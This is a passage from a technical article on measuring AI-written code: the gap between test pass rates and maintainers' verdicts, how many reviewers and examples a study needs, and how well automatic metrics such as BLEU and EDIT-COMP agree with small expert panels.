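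The main results become less precise too. Maintainers would have accepted roughly 21% of all the models' attempts, and adjusting for the baseline raises this to somewhere between 26% and 38%. The uncertainty in the baseline alone puts the gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts at about 18 to 30 percentage points. Adding the sampling error that METR does report (2.7 points) gives a standard error of about 4 points and an interval of about 16 to 32 points for the gap. The share of test-passing changes that maintainers would reject, reported as roughly half, could be anywhere from about a third to 54%.

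So the gap is almost certainly real, at least for these maintainers and projects, but its size is quite uncertain. Reviewing the other half of the golden patches would have taken little extra work and cut the baseline's margin of error from 13 points to about 9.

Dividing by the baseline also makes assumptions that a larger sample wouldn't test. Let $p$ now be the share of a model's changes that deserve to be merged. Suppose maintainers accept a deserving change with probability $s$ and an undeserving one with probability $f$. The share they accept is then

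$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If every golden patch deserves merging, the baseline is an estimate of $s$. Dividing $q$ by $s$ gives the true share only if $f$ is zero, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad change. With $q = 0.34$ and $s = 0.68$, that share is 50% if $f$ is zero, 41% if $f$ is 0.1 and 29% if $f$ is 0.2.

METR's maintainers rarely accepted changes that had failed the tests, which is slight evidence that $f$ is small. But bad changes that pass their tests are presumably harder to recognise, so $f$ could well be higher for the changes in the main study.

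The error could also be in the other direction if maintainers read a patch more harshly because they suspect a model wrote it. Then $s$ would be lower for the models than for the golden patches, and the adjustment would be too small.

### How many reviewers

If reviewers' errors are independent, the average of several scores is more reliable than one score. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the improvement:

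$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of a single reviewer, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs, and $\rho_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers. Solving for $\rho$ gives the reliability of one reviewer when a study reports only the panel's:

$$\rho = \frac{\rho_k}{k-(k-1)\rho_k}.$$

Bauerfeind and colleagues had 11 researchers rate driving simulations produced by generated code, and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.895. Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of a total made up of several parts. If the parts are the 11 raters, an alpha of 0.895 implies a reliability of about 0.44 for one rater, 0.70 for three raters combined and 0.80 for five.

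However, the paper doesn't say that the parts are the raters. Researchers more often calculate Cronbach's alpha for a questionnaire, with the questions as the parts. Alpha is then high when some people give consistently high scores and others consistently low ones, which is a form of disagreement. The paper lists the figure under rater reliability but calls it "internal consistency", which fits either calculation.

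Bauerfeind and colleagues seem to have calculated alpha across questions rather than raters. When they also pulled in the most extreme ratings on each question, which affected 6.82% of ratings, alpha fell to 0.865. This adjustment makes the raters more alike, so an alpha calculated across raters should normally have risen. An alpha calculated across questions could easily fall, because the adjustment removes some of the difference between harsh and generous raters. This isn't proof, but it is a reason to treat 0.44 as an illustration rather than a measurement.

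The studies that report Krippendorff's alpha are a safer starting point, because with scores on a scale it is roughly the reliability of one reviewer. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to three of the values above gives:

| Quality judged | One reviewer | Three | Five | Reviewers needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers about code | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Conciseness of Python summaries | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 3 |
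| Clarity of answers about code | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 9 |

One careful reviewer may be enough to establish whether code is correct, but a dependable score for clarity could take nine. A study that hires three reviewers for everything probably has more than it needs for correctness and too few for clarity.

The gain from each added reviewer also shrinks quickly. Starting from 0.44, five reviewers reach 0.80, and reaching 0.90 takes about seven more. Adding reviewers does not remove a prejudice that they all share, because a shared prejudice counts as agreement in the formula.

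### How many examples

To estimate an acceptance rate $p$ within a margin of $E$, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

independent examples. Near 50%, where the requirement is largest, 96 examples give a margin of ±10 percentage points and 385 give ±5. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

Huang and colleagues sampled 350 of the roughly 3,900 wrong scripts their five models produced, to get a margin of ±5 points. A very large pool would have required 385 scripts, and a standard correction for the smaller pool reduces that to 350. The margin applies to all five models together. Each model contributed about 70 scripts, so a figure for a single model has a margin of about ±12 points.

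The simple interval fails near 0% and 100%. Liu and Böhme compared a model judge with the two PhD students, and it gave the same answer on 48 of the 50 reported flaws. The simple formula puts the upper end of the interval at 101%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If a judge is right on 48 of 50 examples, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 87% to 99%. Its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in a hundred to one in eight.

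A judge could have got most of the 50 cases right by always giving the same answer, so even 87% agreement is less impressive than it may sound. Five methods had reported 912 possible flaws, and only about one in seven or eight matched the known flaw in the code. Liu and Böhme don't report how many of the 50 were matches, but nine would be typical if the judge accepted seven and wrongly rejected two. In that case, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students on 41 of the 50, or 82%.

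Both of the judge's errors were matches that it wrongly rejected. On the same assumption, it recognised seven of nine matches, with an interval of 45% to 94%. Two other checks in the paper give better evidence. Liu and Böhme reviewed every match that the judge accepted and found one mistake. They also examined the 11 flaws that their own method had apparently missed, and concluded that it had found two of them but the judge had wrongly rejected the matches. The judge had correctly credited the method with 39 other flaws, so it seems to recognise most matches.

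A random sample is an inefficient way to check a judge when one answer is rare. If only one change in eight is mergeable, 96 reviews will include about 12 mergeable changes, too few to estimate reliably how often the judge rejects good code. It's better to sample separately from the changes the judge accepted and those it rejected, then weight the results by the size of each group.

### Several outputs for one task

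The formulas above assume independent examples, but evaluations often include several outputs for the same task. If a bug report is misleading, five attempts at fixing the bug may all fail for the same reason, and the fifth adds little information. With $m$ outputs per task, the effective number of examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r},$$

where $n$ is the total number of outputs and $r$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. If $r$ is zero, every output counts in full. If $r$ is 1, each task counts once, however many attempts a reviewer reads.

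If the correlation between attempts at the same issue is $r = 0.5$, METR's 475 attempts, five per issue, give about as much information as 158 independent examples. METR estimated its uncertainty by resampling individual patches, which treats the five attempts as unrelated, whereas resampling whole issues would have accounted for the correlation. METR doesn't report $r$, but even $r = 0.3$ would raise the standard error of the gap from 2.7 points to about 4.

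Two models are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, because both face the same easy and hard problems. Suppose maintainers would accept one model's changes 10 percentage points more often than the other's. If the models attempt separate tasks, each needs about 390 reviewed changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they attempt the same tasks, and maintainers' verdicts on the two models differ on 30% of them, about 230 tasks are enough.

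### More examples, or more reviewers for each

Reviewers' time is limited, so a study has to choose between covering more changes and getting more opinions on each. If different people review each change, the variance of the average acceptance rate is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk},$$

where $n$ is the number of changes, $k$ is the number of reviewers per change, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between changes and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between reviewers of the same change. A fixed budget fixes $nk$, the total number of reviews, and therefore the second term. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, so one reviewer per change is best.

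Take a budget of 300 reviews, an acceptance rate near 50% and a single-reviewer reliability of 0.44:

| Changes | Reviewers per change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | ±5.7 points |
| 100 | 3 | ±7.8 points |
| 60 | 5 | ±9.4 points |

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gives more stable rankings of machine translation systems than rating half as many documents twice.

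The calculation changes if examples are expensive. If preparing an example costs $c_1$ and reviewing it costs $c_2$, the best number of reviewers per example is about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_c^2}}.$$

A task that takes 40 hours to build, like those in FrontierCode, and 50 minutes to review would justify about eight reviewers at the same reliability. A new change to an existing project takes a model only a few minutes of computing, so it still justifies only one reviewer.

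What the study is meant to measure also matters. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated human ratings based on five real datasets, with total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings. In each simulation, one model answered just as people did and another had some errors mixed in. The paper then tested how reliably different measures could distinguish the two.

Accuracy, which compares a model's answers with the most common human answer, usually worked best with one or very few ratings per example. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings of possibly toxic comments, the better model scored higher 86% of the time when each comment had one rating, but only 23% of the time when ten comments had 250 ratings each.

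Measures that compare the whole spread of human opinion usually needed more than ten ratings per example. Pandita and colleagues conclude that adding raters often helps more than adding examples, but that advice applies mainly to these measures. It applies less to a project that wants to know what share of a model's changes it would merge, because that share is closer to a measure of accuracy.

An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that the best split between examples and ratings per example depends on the measure. More examples helped when counting how often one model beat the other, while more ratings per example helped when measuring the average distance between a model's scores and people's. With 1,000 examples, the distance measure needed at least 25 ratings per example.

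None of these simulations involved code, and Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected ratings. Their simulated raters also have no consistent preferences, such as a real maintainer's dislike of long functions in every change, because each rating is a new draw from the opinions about that example.

If each change has only one reviewer, there is also no way to measure how far reviewers agree. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the budget on single reviews and have a second person review a random 100 of the changes.

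### Why four maintainers can't represent all maintainers

Habits matter most when a few people do all the reviewing. For comparing models, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the error variance as

$$\frac{V_{\text{task}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{reviewer}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{nk},$$

where the same $k$ reviewers judge all $n$ tasks. The first term covers models that happen to suit particular tasks, and the last covers everything unexplained. The middle term covers reviewers who consistently prefer a particular model's style. Only more reviewers can reduce that term, because someone who dislikes GPT-5's style will go on disliking it after a thousand patches.

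An acceptance rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are overall. Suppose maintainers' acceptance rates on the same patches have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of four maintainers' rates then has a standard error of 7.5 points, however many patches they read.

METR's results for individual projects suggest that differences of this kind are large. The gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, with standard errors of about 4 to 5 points. The difference between pytest and scikit-learn is more than three times its standard error, which doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline. Either pytest's changes were worse or its maintainer was stricter. METR had one maintainer for pytest and one for Sphinx, so its data can't separate the maintainer's effect from the project's.

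If the three projects were a random sample of all projects, the average gap would be 28 points, give or take 33. This calculation is crude because it uses only three numbers, but it shows how much of METR's apparent precision depends on treating these maintainers and projects as the only ones of interest. The maintainers were the people who answered a cold email, so they weren't a random sample either.

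The number of raters needed also rises when simulations include raters' habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per example rose from 9 to 20 for toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for conversations with chatbots, and the total budget rose too. A study of maintainers could not get nearly that many people to review each change. It is more realistic to recruit more maintainers and give each of them fewer changes, with some overlap.

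### Sample sizes by purpose

The figures below assume randomly chosen changes and, unless the table states otherwise, one output per task. Margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Purpose | Changes to review | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough acceptance rate for one model | 96 | 1 per change | ±10 points near 50% |
| More precise acceptance rate | 385 | 1 per change | ±5 points near 50% |
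| Baseline from human-written patches, if maintainers accept about 68% | 84 or 335 | 1 per change | ±10 or ±5 points |
| Detecting a 10-point difference between two models | About 230 from each, on the same tasks | 1 per change | 80% chance of detection, if verdicts differ on 30% of tasks |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 100 | 2 per change | Kappa within about ±0.17 |
| Checking a model judge that agrees with experts 96% of the time | 200 | At least 1 per change | Interval of about 92% to 98% |
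| Dependable score for each change | Every change that matters | 1 to 9 per change, depending on the quality judged | Reliability of about 0.80 |
| Acceptance rate among maintainers in general | 30 for each maintainer | At least 12 maintainers | About ±11 points, if their acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 15 points |

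## Checking an automatic score against a small expert panel

Having experts review every output of every model is too expensive, so researchers often pay a small panel once. The experts rate a sample of outputs, a program scores the same outputs, and the researchers calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. If the agreement looks good, they use only the automatic score from then on.

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation,

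$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $x_i$ is the automatic score of item $i$, $y_i$ is the experts' rating, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the items' positions in the two rankings. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

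$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two positions and $n$ is the number of items.

### Ranking models and judging single outputs

An item can be a whole model or a single output, and the choice makes a large difference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define both versions for text summaries, and the definitions carry over to code. With $N$ models and $M$ tasks, they are

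$$r_{\text{models}} = \operatorname{Corr}_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_j y_{ij}\right), \qquad r_{\text{outputs}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\operatorname{Corr}_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_{ij},\,y_{ij}\right).$$

One way to check an automatic score against an expert panel is to average each model's scores over all the tasks and correlate the automatic averages with the panel's. Another is to compare the automatic and panel scores for the models' outputs on one task at a time. Some researchers instead put every output into a single correlation, which is also higher when the automatic score distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones.

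Suppose two models attempt the same four tasks, with experts rating from 1 to 5 and an automatic score running from 0 to 100:

| Task | Experts, model A | Experts, model B | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 65 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 50 | 55 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.5 | 47.5 | 65.0 |

The score ranks the models correctly, but it is higher for the worse output on tasks 1 and 2. It could help a company decide which model to buy, but it would be no better than chance for deciding which of two changes to merge.

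Rankings of models are easier to get right because random errors partly cancel when we average. Averaging over 30 tasks shrinks them by a factor of about 5.5, but it doesn't reduce an error that favours the same model every time, such as a preference for its formatting.

Comparisons between models are limited by how few models there are. If five models attempt 30 tasks, there are 150 outputs but only five averages. In a typical result, *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), a study of computer-generated text, reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.73 between automatic measures and human ratings across whole systems, of which only the highest was statistically significant. Across single sentences, the correlations were lower, but all were significant.

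### How large a lead has to be

Evtikhiev and colleagues, in *Out of the BLEU*, asked how far apart two models' similarity scores must be before developers would agree that one is better. They took 472 small Python problems from a dataset called CoNaLa, most with one-line solutions, and collected answers from five models. Sixteen developers (12, according to the paper's introduction) graded the answers from 0, for irrelevant, to 4, for a snippet that solves the problem. Each answer received about 4.5 grades. On a scale of 0 to 100, the averages were:

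| Model | Developers' grade | BLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 8.7 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| TranX | 26.7 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| TranX with extra training | 35.2 | 31.5 | 31.1 |
| TranX with extra training and reranking | 40.1 | 33.1 | 32.7 |
| Codex | 59.9 | 33.0 | 42.8 |

The correlation with the developers' grades is 0.85 for BLEU and above 0.99 for ChrF. Despite this correlation, BLEU gives Codex, by far the best model, the same score as a model that developers graded 20 points lower. Codex had seen only three examples from the dataset, whereas the other models had trained on it, so Codex may have written correct answers in a different style.

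Five models make only ten pairs, too few to work out how large a lead is needed. Evtikhiev and colleagues therefore created synthetic models by taking a real model's answers and replacing between 1% and 30% of them with better or worse ones, according to the developers' grades. That gave them about 3,300 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the automatic score and the grades each showed a statistically significant difference, and counted how often the two verdicts disagreed:

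| Difference in automatic score | BLEU disagrees with developers | ChrF disagrees with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 85.5% | 64.7% |
| Significant, under 2 points | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 16.2% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| Significant, over 10 points | 0.6% | 0% |

They recommend a lead of at least five points before claiming that one model is better. For BLEU, five points isn't enough, since 12% of its comparisons were still wrong when the lead was between five and ten points. When BLEU scores showed no significant difference between two models, the developers' grades usually did (top row).

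A weakness in the method probably explains the oddly low error rates for leads under two points. A lead that small is normally significant only if the two models share nearly all their answers, and here the few that differ are ones the researchers swapped because of the developers' grades. Two real models with close scores would differ in many more ways. The 3,300 pairs also come from just five sets of answers, so they contain much less information than 3,300 independent pairs would.

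The threshold also changed with the dataset. On 66 Python classes for cards in the game Hearthstone, Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend a lead of two points. But BLEU disagreed with the graders on 27% of pairs that were more than four points apart, so no lead they tested made BLEU reliable on this dataset.

They didn't analyse single answers, because earlier work on machine translation suggested that each would need at least 15 grades. That is true if someone wants a stable grade for each answer, but a correlation over hundreds of answers can tolerate noisy grades. As *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out, noise in human ratings keeps even a perfect automatic score from reaching a correlation of 1. If the noise is random, the reduction is predictable:

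$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ graders, from the Spearman–Brown formula. If one developer's reliability is 0.5, the average of 4.5 grades has a reliability of about 0.82, and a true correlation of 0.40 shows up as 0.36. The comparison would have been worth making.

### Code that fails its tests and is still useful

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) had 49 professional programmers from a large technology company rate individual Python functions that five models had written for 60 HumanEval problems. The programmers saw each function next to the reference solution and judged whether the two did the same thing, how useful the function would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to fix. The researchers excluded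 three people who had rushed and done worse than chance, which left 290 functions with about two ratings each.

Programmers rated 75 of the 77 functions that passed their tests at least "somewhat useful", but they also rated 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) at least that highly. Some failed functions are easy to fix. In the shop function, for example, a programmer can correct the line `if xs:` by adding `not`.

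Usefulness ratings correlated with repair effort ratings at 0.94 and with accuracy ratings at 0.87. Both figures are probably inflated, because the same person gave all three ratings one after another and would have wanted them to be consistent.

Test results correlated with usefulness at 0.61, and edit similarity at 0.48. Dibia and colleagues then combined them:

$$\text{combined} = \min(1,\ \text{pass} + \text{edit similarity}),$$

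where "pass" is 1 if the function passes its tests and 0 otherwise. A function that passes scores 1 no matter how it is written, and one that fails gets partial credit for resembling the reference. In the shop example, the correct line `if len(xs) == 0:` rises from 0.375 to 1, while `if xs:` stays at 0.6. The combined score correlated with usefulness at 0.70, which Dibia and colleagues report as a 14% improvement over tests alone.

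They thought of this formula after examining the same 290 functions they tested it on, and they call it a first attempt. A formula chosen this way usually does somewhat worse on new data.

The choice of problems also favoured it. For the strongest of the five models, tests and similarity disagreed on about 30% of HumanEval problems, but the researchers made these problems two thirds of the sample because they wanted to study the disagreements. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it overrepresents failing functions that closely resemble the solution. Among all failing functions, the share that programmers find useful is probably below 42%.

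Being a useful starting point is a much lower standard than being ready to merge. Dibia and colleagues had in mind a programmer who accepts a suggestion while typing and then edits it. An agent that submits a finished pull request has to meet the higher standard, and a change that is almost correct may take a maintainer more time than it saves.

### Eleven researchers and 30 driving scenes

Bauerfeind and colleagues also combined a measure of resemblance with a check on whether the code works, and their study shows how little a small panel can establish. They wanted models to write Scenic, a Python-like language for describing traffic scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. A typical request describes a car following a road when a pedestrian suddenly crosses. The 30 requests were divided equally into easy, medium and hard.

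The expert study covered five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two sizes of Qwen2.5Coder, an open model for programming. The two Qwen models have 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each of the five used whichever prompt style had scored best in an earlier automatic evaluation, so the automatic scores had already influenced what the experts saw.

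Eleven researchers with automotive experience watched a video of each simulation that ran, alongside its code and a reference simulation. GPT-4o came first with 52.8 out of 100, well below the 93.8 that the experts gave the reference simulations. The larger Qwen model came second, with about 88% of GPT-4o's score.

The researchers then compared these ratings with seven automatic scores. CrystalBLEU is a version of BLEU that ignores the commonest runs of tokens. EDIT-COMP is the researchers' own proposal, which combines edit similarity $s$ and the percentage of scripts that compile $c$, both from 0 to 100:

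$$\text{EDIT-COMP} = \frac{2sc}{s+c}.$$

| Automatic score | Pearson, across 5 models | Spearman, across 5 models | Pearson, across single files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| ChrF | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| EDIT-COMP | 0.81 | 0.90 | – |
| Scripts that compile | 0.77 | 0.53 | – |
| Scripts that produce a simulation | 0.54 | 0.30 | – |

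For single files, ChrF did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.35. If the scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.34 means that ChrF would give the better of two random files a higher score about 61% of the time. The 95% interval for the correlation, 0.14 to 0.52, corresponds to a range of 54% to 68%. Noisy ratings can't explain much of why the correlation is low. Even if a single expert's reliability were only 0.2, the correction above would raise 0.34 to just 0.40.

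Part of the drop from 0.85 to 0.34 comes from no longer averaging the scores, but the two columns also measure different things. The models produced 90 working simulations from 150 attempts, and only those 90 had videos for the experts to rate. Bauerfeind and colleagues attribute Gemini's low score to the fact that it produced only 11 simulations, most of them good, so the 60 failures seem to count as zero in a model's overall score. The correlation across models therefore depends partly on how often the code runs, while the correlation across files leaves out the code that failed to run, which is the easiest to judge.

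### What five models can establish

The approximate 95% interval for a correlation, from the formula used earlier for PairEval, shrinks slowly as models are added. For the 0.845 that Bauerfeind and colleagues found for edit similarity, it would be:

| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.15 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.46 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.64 to 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.70 to 0.92 |

With five models, the data are compatible with both a nearly perfect score and one unrelated to the experts' opinion. The formula may even understate the uncertainty. Deutsch and colleagues tested it on text summaries by calculating an interval from half of the data and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other half. For comparisons of whole models, the 95% intervals did so only 72% to 87% of the time.

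A correlation from so few models can also depend heavily on one of them. Gemini's edit similarity was 0.45, while the other four models were between 0.59 and 0.66. The researchers don't report the correlation without Gemini, so readers can't tell whether edit similarity separates the other four. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) shows how much a few systems can change a correlation. One automatic score for English–German translation correlated with human ratings at 0.92 across 22 systems, but at −0.01 without two outliers. In German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four.

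The evidence for EDIT-COMP is its rank correlation of 0.9 with the experts' ranking of five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. One matches the experts' ranking exactly ($\rho = 1$), and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours ($\rho = 0.9$). A random ranking would therefore reach 0.9 or more with probability 5/120, or about 0.04. Counting equally strong negative correlations doubles that to about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

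The researchers chose EDIT-COMP after seeing the ratings, which that calculation doesn't account for. They tried several combinations and kept the one whose ranking of these five models best matched the experts'. If someone tries ten unrelated scores on five models, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 is about 35%. The combinations here were surely related, so the true chance is lower, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

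EDIT-COMP's advantage over edit similarity is also tiny. Its rank correlation with the experts is 0.9 rather than 0.8, which means it puts one pair of neighbouring models in a different order from the experts instead of two. The recommendation therefore depends on a single pair of models, and EDIT-COMP does slightly worse than edit similarity on Pearson's correlation.

Bauerfeind and colleagues report that edit similarity correlates with the experts' ratings significantly better than BLEU does ($p < 0.05$). The correlations are 0.85 and 0.81, each calculated from five models. The researchers say they used Williams tests, but they cite a 1971 method for comparing doses of a drug. They may have meant to cite Williams's 1959 test for comparing correlations. Seven scores also make 21 pairs to compare, and the researchers don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. When Deutsch and colleagues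 tried the 1959 test on ratings of 16 summarisation models, it almost never detected a difference they had built in. The test detects differences more often when correlations are high, but a significant result from five models still needs more explanation than Bauerfeind and colleagues give.

The experts' ratings are a better standard for the simulations than for the code. Nine of the 11 experts had used traffic simulators and seven had used CARLA, but only five had ever used Scenic. All of them could judge whether the video matched the request, but fewer could judge whether the code was sensible, and a clumsy script can still produce the right video.

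The researchers also clipped the most extreme ratings, about 83 of the 1,220, moving them closer to the rest, which makes this problem worse. Clipping protects the average against accidental clicks. But if one of the five people who knew Scenic noticed a fault that the other ten missed, clipping would have pulled that rating towards the majority. Publishing the correlations with and without clipping would have shown whether clipping changed them.

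### The small Qwen model and Claude

Bauerfeind and colleagues went on to rank 13 models by EDIT-COMP. The smallest of the two Qwen models from the expert study came fifth and Claude Sonnet 4 came seventh, although the experts had preferred Claude. The scores show why:

| Model | Edit similarity | Scripts that compile | EDIT-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5Coder 1.5B | 58.5 | 90.0% | 70.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8 | 73.3% | 66.5 |

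Claude's code was slightly closer to the reference, but fewer of its scripts compiled (22 of 30 against 27). That difference could well be luck. The small model's simulations often left out important parts of the scene or added things nobody had asked for, and a compile check can't detect this. The researchers note that a file containing only comments would compile.

Another result from the same paper shows the problem more clearly. With three standard example scripts in the prompt, everything the small Qwen model wrote compiled and ran, though it may have done little more than copy the examples. Its edit similarity was only 24.7, against 43.9 for GPT-4o with the same kind of prompt. But only 37% of GPT-4o's scripts compiled, so their EDIT-COMP scores are almost equal, at 39.6 for Qwen and 40.0 for GPT-4o.

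EDIT-COMP very probably made the same mistake about Claude when ranking the original five models. Its order differed from the experts' only in swapping two adjacent models, and Claude and the small Qwen model are adjacent in the published scores. Because the correlation with the experts' ranking was still 0.9, the score looked nearly perfect despite the error.

Bauerfeind and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and don't expect the full ranking to survive human evaluation. They argue that an automatic score is still useful for choosing the most promising models and prompts for experts to review. They also advise against using these scores on small datasets, and say that even their own 30 requests are too few.

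This is a fair defence of automatic scores in general, since a score used to narrow the field only has to keep the good candidates, in any order. But EDIT-COMP might also drop good candidates. If the researchers had used it to choose five of the 13 models for the experts, they would have kept the small Qwen model and dropped Claude. They would also have dropped GPT-5, which came tenth, but nobody knows whether that would have been a mistake because no expert rated its simulations.

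The defence would be stronger if the researchers had checked how many models they need to keep. A shortlist of seven would have included Claude. To choose the length, they would need to know how often the score ranks a good model low, and they can't learn that from five models.

### Getting more from the same panel

Bauerfeind and colleagues could have learned much more from their 1,220 ratings by assigning three experts to each output instead of 11. They could then have covered all 13 models on all 30 requests with at most 1,170 ratings. An observed correlation of 0.845 would have had an interval of about 0.55 to 0.95 instead of −0.15 to 0.99. The real gain would be smaller, though still large, because six of the 13 models are sizes of the same Qwen model and may make similar mistakes. Each output's rating would be noisier, but this matters less because the noise largely averages out over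 30 requests.

The easiest way to avoid choosing a formula that matches the experts' ratings by luck is to choose it before they begin. Edit similarity already existed, so a study that set out to test only that score could use every rating to test it. A researcher who wants to design a new score has to hold some data back, which makes the test less precise when there are few models. Splitting 13 models into six for design and seven for the test would widen the confidence interval for the same correlation to about 0.25 to 0.98.

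A score for single outputs is easier to test on problems that weren't used to design it. Dibia and colleagues could have designed their combined score on 30 of the 60 problems and tested it once on the other 30. The split has to be by problem because the five models' answers to the same problem tend to resemble one another. Splitting the answers at random would put near copies on both sides.

The sample should also contain the kinds of output people intend to score, including code that fails to run. Researchers should report results with and without that code. If they deliberately pick difficult cases, as Dibia and colleagues did, they can reweight the results to match the proportions in the full set.

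Automatic scoring takes almost no effort, so it need not be limited to the outputs that experts read. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) recommends using every test output to estimate each model's automatic score. This removes part of the noise and narrows the confidence interval, though it can't make up for having too few models or unreliable ratings.

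Confidence intervals for the correlation should allow for the choice of models as well as tasks. Deutsch and colleagues do this by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw both models and tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the correlation each time. In their tests on held-out data, intervals that redrew only the tasks contained the correlation across models 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% when both were redrawn. With both redrawn, the interval for ROUGE-2, a common measure of summaries, implied that it could rank anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs of models in the wrong order on one set of 16 models.

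The share of model pairs that the score puts in the wrong order is more useful than a correlation to someone choosing a model. Mathur and colleagues recommend reporting these errors by the size of the gap between the two models' scores, as Evtikhiev and colleagues later did for code. For single outputs, the equivalent is how often the score favors the worse of two answers to the same request. A score can pass one of these checks and fail the other, so a panel that has tested only the ranking of models hasn't shown that the score can be used to choose which change to merge.

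## Correcting automatic scores with a small reviewed sample

Tests can rank models correctly even if they pass too many of every model's patches. Researchers can have experts review a sample of the patches, estimate from their verdicts how much too high the automatic scores are, and subtract that amount from the scores.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 patches for a company's software, and 600 of them pass the tests. The company wants to know what share its maintainers would accept, so they review a random 100:

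| | Maintainers accept | Maintainers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Tests fail | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The maintainers accept 38%, so the tests' 60% is about 22 points too high. The standard error of the 38% is $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.62/100}$, or 4.85 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 48%. The company has test results for the other 900 patches and wants to use them to narrow that interval without paying for more reviews.

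### Working back from the error rates

Let $\theta$ be the share of patches that the maintainers would accept. The formula that allowed for mistaken verdicts by METR's maintainers works equally well for mistakes by the tests. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, it is

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

In the example, the tests pass 36 of the 38 patches that the maintainers accept, a sensitivity of 0.947. The tests fail 38 of the 62 patches that the maintainers reject, a specificity of 0.613. The estimate is therefore $0.213/0.560$, or 38%.

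Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that pass good and bad patches equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate shifts the estimate by 1.8 points when J is 0.56 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J before trusting any corrected score.

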